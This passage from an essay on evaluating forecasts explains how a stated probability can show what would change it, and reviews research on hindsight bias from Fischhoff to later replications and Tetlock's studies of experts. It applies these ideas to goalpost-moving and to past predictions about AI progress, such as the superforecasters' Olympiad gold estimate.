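A more serious complaint is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. You might give 50% to a coin landing heads and 50% to a claim you have never thought about. An hour's reading could move the second to 20% or 80% but wouldn't change the first. You can convey the difference by saying what would change your estimate. For example, the professor might say, "I put it at 30%. If Larch passes next month's independent test, I'll go up to 60%, and if it fails, I'll go down to 15%."

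Her figures can also be checked for consistency. Her present 30% must equal the average of the 60% she would give if Larch passes and the 15% she would give if it fails, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. That means she must give Larch a one-in-three chance of passing (⅓ × 60% + ⅔ × 15% = 30%). If she is almost sure it will pass, her present figure should already be close to 60%.

Readers can still misunderstand an honestly stated probability. Gilead worries that people who see a 70% chance of war will conclude that war is coming. Giving both probabilities, as in "70% yes, 30% no", may help a little. Some claims are too vague and shouldn't have a probability yet. Until someone says what "real work" means, a 25% chance that agents can do it is no more informative than the professor's original remark.

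## Looking back without hindsight bias

Suppose an AI system passes the professor's accounting test before the end of 2027. She had given this a 25% chance, but when someone asks her a year later what she expected, she may well say "about fifty-fifty" and believe it. This is hindsight bias, which makes people think their own forecasts were better than they were and makes other people's reasonable mistakes look foolish. Psychologists have found it in many studies over fifty years, although recent attempts to repeat the original experiment have produced different estimates of its strength.

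### Gurkhas, and Nixon in Peking

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In the first, Israeli students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described the 1814 outbreak of war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, who had only about 12,000 men but knew how to fight in the mountains. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the war had ended. Each of these groups read a different ending, so three of the four read a false one. All the students then gave a probability to each of the four possible outcomes.

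| Outcome | Average chance from students told nothing | Average chance from students told it had happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British victory (the true outcome) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff used four events and several classes of students, which gave him 24 comparisons like these. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The outcome they read also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its importance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

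Some of this could be sensible, since someone who learns that the British won has learned something about wars of this kind. So in his second experiment Fischhoff told students an ending but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told. In the third, he asked students who knew the ending to guess how students who didn't know it had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. Students who knew the ending had trouble imagining not knowing it, both for themselves and for others.

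Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested how well people remembered their own forecasts. In 1972, before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow, they asked students for the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and about six months after the trips, they asked the same students, without warning, to remember their numbers. About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had for events they thought had happened. Only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities for events they thought hadn't happened, which is hardly more than chance.

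The students forgot most of their surprises. By their own account, 10% of the events they had called impossible had happened. But very few of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth explain why this matters with the example of a forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance, sees it happen and remembers having said 50%. She may resolve to prepare better for events she thinks are 50% likely, but she will be unprepared again the next time an event she gives a 30% chance happens.

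### How far a memory has moved

You can measure the bias by comparing how far the remembered number has moved with how far it could have moved. If the event happened:

shift = (remembered forecast − original forecast) ÷ (100% − original forecast)

Say a columnist gave a 10% chance that an AI system would refute a famous conjecture by the summer, and it did. She now remembers saying 30%. Her memory has moved (30 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10), or 22%, of the way to certainty. If the event didn't happen, certainty is 0%, so the formula becomes (original − remembered) ÷ original. The measure is unreliable for forecasts that were close to certain, because misremembering 98% as 99% counts as a 50% shift.

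One case like this doesn't prove hindsight bias, because the columnist may have forgotten. People who forget a very low number usually guess something more moderate, whether or not the event happened. But forgetting alone can't move the same forecast in opposite directions. The lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to their data in the Nixon study imply that students typically remembered a 50% forecast as about 73% if they thought the event had happened and 39% if they thought it hadn't. So anyone who checks their own memory for hindsight bias should include forecasts of things that never happened.

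### Later studies and failed replications

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found that hindsight bias has a modest effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (*The hindsight bias*, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, leaving out results with missing effect sizes. The two figures nearly agree, since a correlation of 0.17 equals about 0.35 standard deviations. An effect of 0.39 means that if someone who knows an outcome is paired with someone who doesn't, the one who knows will give it the higher probability in about 61 pairs out of 100.

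Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect size of 0.60. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered repeat of the second experiment with 431 Brazilians, found no significant difference, and its pooled comparisons gave an effect size of 0.12. Both failures added the same questions about depression, so they may not be fully independent.

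Despite the failures to repeat the Gurkha experiment, other studies have found hindsight bias. Chen and colleagues' second study, with 608 people, successfully repeated a related 1977 experiment, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports that, after a task, 399 people remembered their earlier confidence as closer to their actual performance than it had been (an effect of 0.36). But the size of the bias clearly varies, and a particular commentator doesn't necessarily have it just because her forecast sounds better in retrospect.

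It's also uncertain whether the bias makes people overconfident about their next forecast. Roese and Vohs (2012), in a review also titled *Hindsight Bias*, cite an experiment in which encouraging the bias made people more confident about betting on horse races. But Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, says that, as far as he knows, researchers had long speculated about this effect on later judgements without empirical evidence.

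### "I said so", "it had to happen" and "I knew it"

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three forms. After an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's 1946 conjecture in May 2026, a mathematician might misremember her forecast, recalling 20% when she had said 5%. She might think the result was inevitable, given how much computing power OpenAI had. Or she might think she personally could have foreseen it. Looking up her old forecast would correct only her memory, and she could still feel that the result had been inevitable.

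The forms of hindsight bias can even move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of what they had expected shifted towards the outcome by 7.2 points, yet they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before they knew it. So someone who sincerely says "nobody could have seen this coming" may still remember her prediction as closer to the outcome than it was.

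People's role in a failure seems to affect whether they claim to have foreseen it. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who felt in control tend to say they couldn't have known, which protects them from blame, while bystanders say they knew all along, which makes them look clever. If that applies to AI, a company whose launch disappoints will call the problems unforeseeable, and commentators will call them obvious. Neither account is good evidence of what anyone could have known before the launch.

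A neat explanation makes an outcome seem more inevitable. After GPT-5's reception, the explanation that "bigger models have stopped helping" made the disappointment seem bound to happen. If GPT-5 had been a triumph, people could have explained that too, by pointing to better training and a large budget. Roese and Vohs note that even surprising outcomes can produce a strong hindsight bias if people find a story that accounts for the surprise.

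Learning from an outcome isn't always a bias. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes research by Groß and colleagues in which people whose memories shifted towards the facts also got better at estimating things they hadn't seen before. According to Roese and Vohs, whether it's a bias depends on what you use the knowledge for. A radiologist who finds a tumour on a new scan should use that knowledge to treat the patient, but not to decide that a colleague should have seen the tumour on last year's scan.

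### The AI effect

In a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, students who were told that the British had won a war against the Gurkhas judged the relevance of the facts differently from students told of other outcomes. Similarly, when a machine succeeds at a task, people decide that the task never needed intelligence, which is known as the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979), describes critics responding to one new program after another by saying that it wasn't really thinking. The effect is usually summarised as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", a line attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, who said his actual remark was about intelligence, not AI.

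After a failure, people say it was obviously hype all along. Hinton's advice about radiologists now looks absurd, and it's easy to forget that Gans found the argument compelling when he heard it. METR's trial with programmers is better evidence of what people expected, because METR collected specialists' forecasts first. The specialists expected a large speed-up, and the programmers slowed down, which suggests that the result wasn't obvious in advance.

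People can have a good reason to change their criteria. They pick a test because they believe only an intelligent system could pass it. If a system passes and can do nothing else, they have learned that the test was a poor proxy for intelligence, and it would be silly to keep using it.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter predicted that programs able to beat anyone at chess would "not be exclusively chess players" but would have general intelligence. Deep Blue could only play chess. In February 1996, after it had won a game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. Because his earlier prediction is in print, readers can see that his change of mind was reasonable. If a critic had made the same remark without ever having said what a win at chess would show, nobody could have told whether he had learned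 something or was making an excuse.

We can tell learning from moving the goalposts by checking what the person said beforehand that success would show. Suppose the professor wrote, "If a system closes 45 of the 50 sets of accounts, I'll accept that AI can do a small firm's routine bookkeeping." A system closes 47. If she now says that bookkeeping is only arithmetic, she has moved the goalposts, because she knew what bookkeeping involved when she chose the test. If she finds that the same system fails on fifty new sets, she has a good reason to reject the test, and she should say she was wrong to trust it. If she wrote nothing beforehand, nobody can tell whether she has learned something or moved the goalposts, and it's best to treat her new criterion as a new claim made today.

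A criterion can allow for a series of tests. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He published this on the day OpenAI announced o3's high score on the first version, so it isn't evidence of how he had planned to interpret that result. But it came before the second and third versions, so when AI solves one benchmark, ARC Prize can release another without moving the goalposts. However, a criterion like this takes a long time to satisfy.

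Enthusiasts change their criteria too. In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". In August, soon after GPT-5's disappointing launch, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". His reason was fair, since people define AGI in many ways, but they already did in January.

### Tetlock's experts and their excuses

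The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades studying how accurate experts are and how they react to being wrong, and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the mid-1980s, he recruited 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living, and by 2003 they had given him more than 80,000 probability estimates. They typically estimated how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

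On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave each answer a one-in-three chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. About 15% of the events they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they had called certain didn't. They were no more accurate on their own specialities than on other subjects. Experts who combined many ideas and doubted all of them did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

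The experts whom journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. One likely reason is that a confident expert with a simple story makes a better guest than one who adds many qualifications. Fame may also make people more confident. Nobody seems to have properly tested whether this pattern holds for AI commentators, and it may not hold for everyone famous, since Todd found that company leaders did better than most forecasters. Still, fame is not a reason to trust a commentator's forecasts.

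Tetlock's experts also had hindsight bias. In 1988 he asked some of them how likely the Soviet Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power within five years, which it did. He and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the experts later remembered giving probabilities 31 percentage points higher, on average, than those they had given. One who had said 20% remembered saying 70%.

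When Tetlock asked experts about their failed forecasts, many defended the thinking behind them. "I was almost right" is a common defence. Kurzweil used a version of it when he graded his forecasts for 2009 and counted 13 that were only "essentially correct" as hits. Some sceptics did something similar when they defended Apple's paper on reasoning models by making only the weaker claim that the models were unreliable.

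Another excuse is "only the timing was wrong". Hinton says something close to this about radiologists, although he had given a deadline of five years, or perhaps ten. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 greatly improved on GPT-3. In November 2024, after reports that larger models were bringing smaller gains, he wrote that he had been right. He had a point about pre-training, but anyone who acted on the 2022 headline would have been unprepared for GPT-4. People who say they were merely early should give a new date and accept the same excuse from their opponents.

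Other defences vary in how well they hold up:

| Defence | An AI case it fits | How well it holds up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Something outside my control got in the way" | In April 2020 Musk called regulatory approval "the big unknown" for Tesla's robotaxis | Badly: a year earlier he had said he was confident of approval somewhere in 2020 |
| "Nobody has really tried" | AI researchers expected AI to master Angry Birds | Quite well: the survey asked what a leading laboratory could do if it tried |
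| "I never said that" | Dreyfus lost to a chess program | Well for chess: his remark was about the programs of the day |
| "It was the right mistake" | OpenAI held back its largest GPT-2 model in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it in November after seeing no strong evidence of any | Fairly well: OpenAI had said from the start that it wasn't sure it was right |
| "Unlikely things sometimes happen" | Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold | Badly: their forecasts for three other AI tests were too low as well |

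Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts failed often used such defences, saying they had nearly been right, but those whose forecasts succeeded seldom said they had nearly been wrong. A fair reviewer should also ask whether the successful forecasts, including Schmidt's on mathematics, were lucky.

### Which remedies work

Warning people about hindsight bias seems to have no discernible effect, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's review of his own work and the research that followed. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, training people to judge their own abilities better made no significant difference either. Expertise may not help. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise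 and bias.

Writing a forecast down solves the memory problem only if you read it again. In the Nixon study, Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had never made a forecast what they would have said before the trips. Their answers had much the same bias as the memories of students who had made one. A vivid memory can't replace the record either. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who said they remembered their earlier answers exactly showed more bias than those who only recognised the story, though only 36 answers fell into the first group. So the professor should look up her 25% before she tries to remember it. It also helps if she wrote down her reasons, since she can't tell from the number alone why failure had seemed likely.

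The remedy with the best experimental support is to consider how things might have gone otherwise. Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 study in which doctors read about a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Some also had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been right. These doctors showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some. Similar exercises have worked in accounting, law and political analysis.

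For the Erdős result, a mathematician could explain why the conjecture might not have been refuted in May 2026. It might have been true, or the model might never have tried methods from the other branch of mathematics. Two or three such explanations are enough, because people who have to think of ten find it difficult and may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened. The exercise can also backfire if the alternative merely explains the outcome. Saying "GPT-5 would have been a triumph if OpenAI had built a bigger model" makes the disappointment seem even more inevitable, although it sounds open-minded.

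Having someone else grade your forecasts removes the temptation to be generous to yourself. The volunteers who graded Kurzweil's statements were much harsher than he was, though this is one case and not an experiment. Outside graders have hindsight bias too. In Fischhoff's third experiment, people who knew an outcome exaggerated how likely it had seemed to others. This bias matters little when a grader applies a rule set in advance, such as "45 of the 50 sets", but a lot when she has to decide whether a forecast was reasonable. In that case, it would be better for her to read the forecaster's argument before learning what happened, though this is no longer possible for a famous event like the release of ChatGPT.

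### What could the superforecasters have known?

Judging an old forecast fairly means considering the evidence available at the time. Superforecasters' estimate of a 2.3% chance that AI would win an Olympiad gold is a good test because it now looks ridiculous.

The first step is to collect what people knew by October 2022, when the forecasts closed, including evidence for and against rapid progress. The best score on MATH had recently risen far beyond forecasters' expectations. But MATH problems need only short answers rather than the proofs required at the Olympiad, and no AI system was close to winning a medal. It would be unfair to blame the superforecasters for ignoring ChatGPT, which did not exist yet, or OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was still almost two years from release.

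Forecasts that other informed people made at the time also help. In February 2022, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published forecasts for a gold-level result by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky, who is well known for expecting sudden leaps in AI, gave it more than 16%. Both wrote before the jump on MATH, so a reasonable forecast in October might have been between 10% and 25%, though anyone choosing that range today, knowing the outcome, will probably set it a little too high.

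By this standard, the superforecasters' 2.3% was too low by a factor of perhaps four to ten, and the experts' 8.6% was only slightly too low. The superforecasters could have avoided part of their error by taking the jump on MATH more seriously, but the error is much smaller than it looks when you compare 2.3% with what happened. Their Brier score is still bad, because it depends only on the forecast and the outcome, not on the reasoning.

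The result was also closer than it now seems. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, and the cutoff for gold that year was 35. If each had scored one point less, the superforecasters would have looked wise, and many people would now believe they had always known that a language model couldn't win gold.
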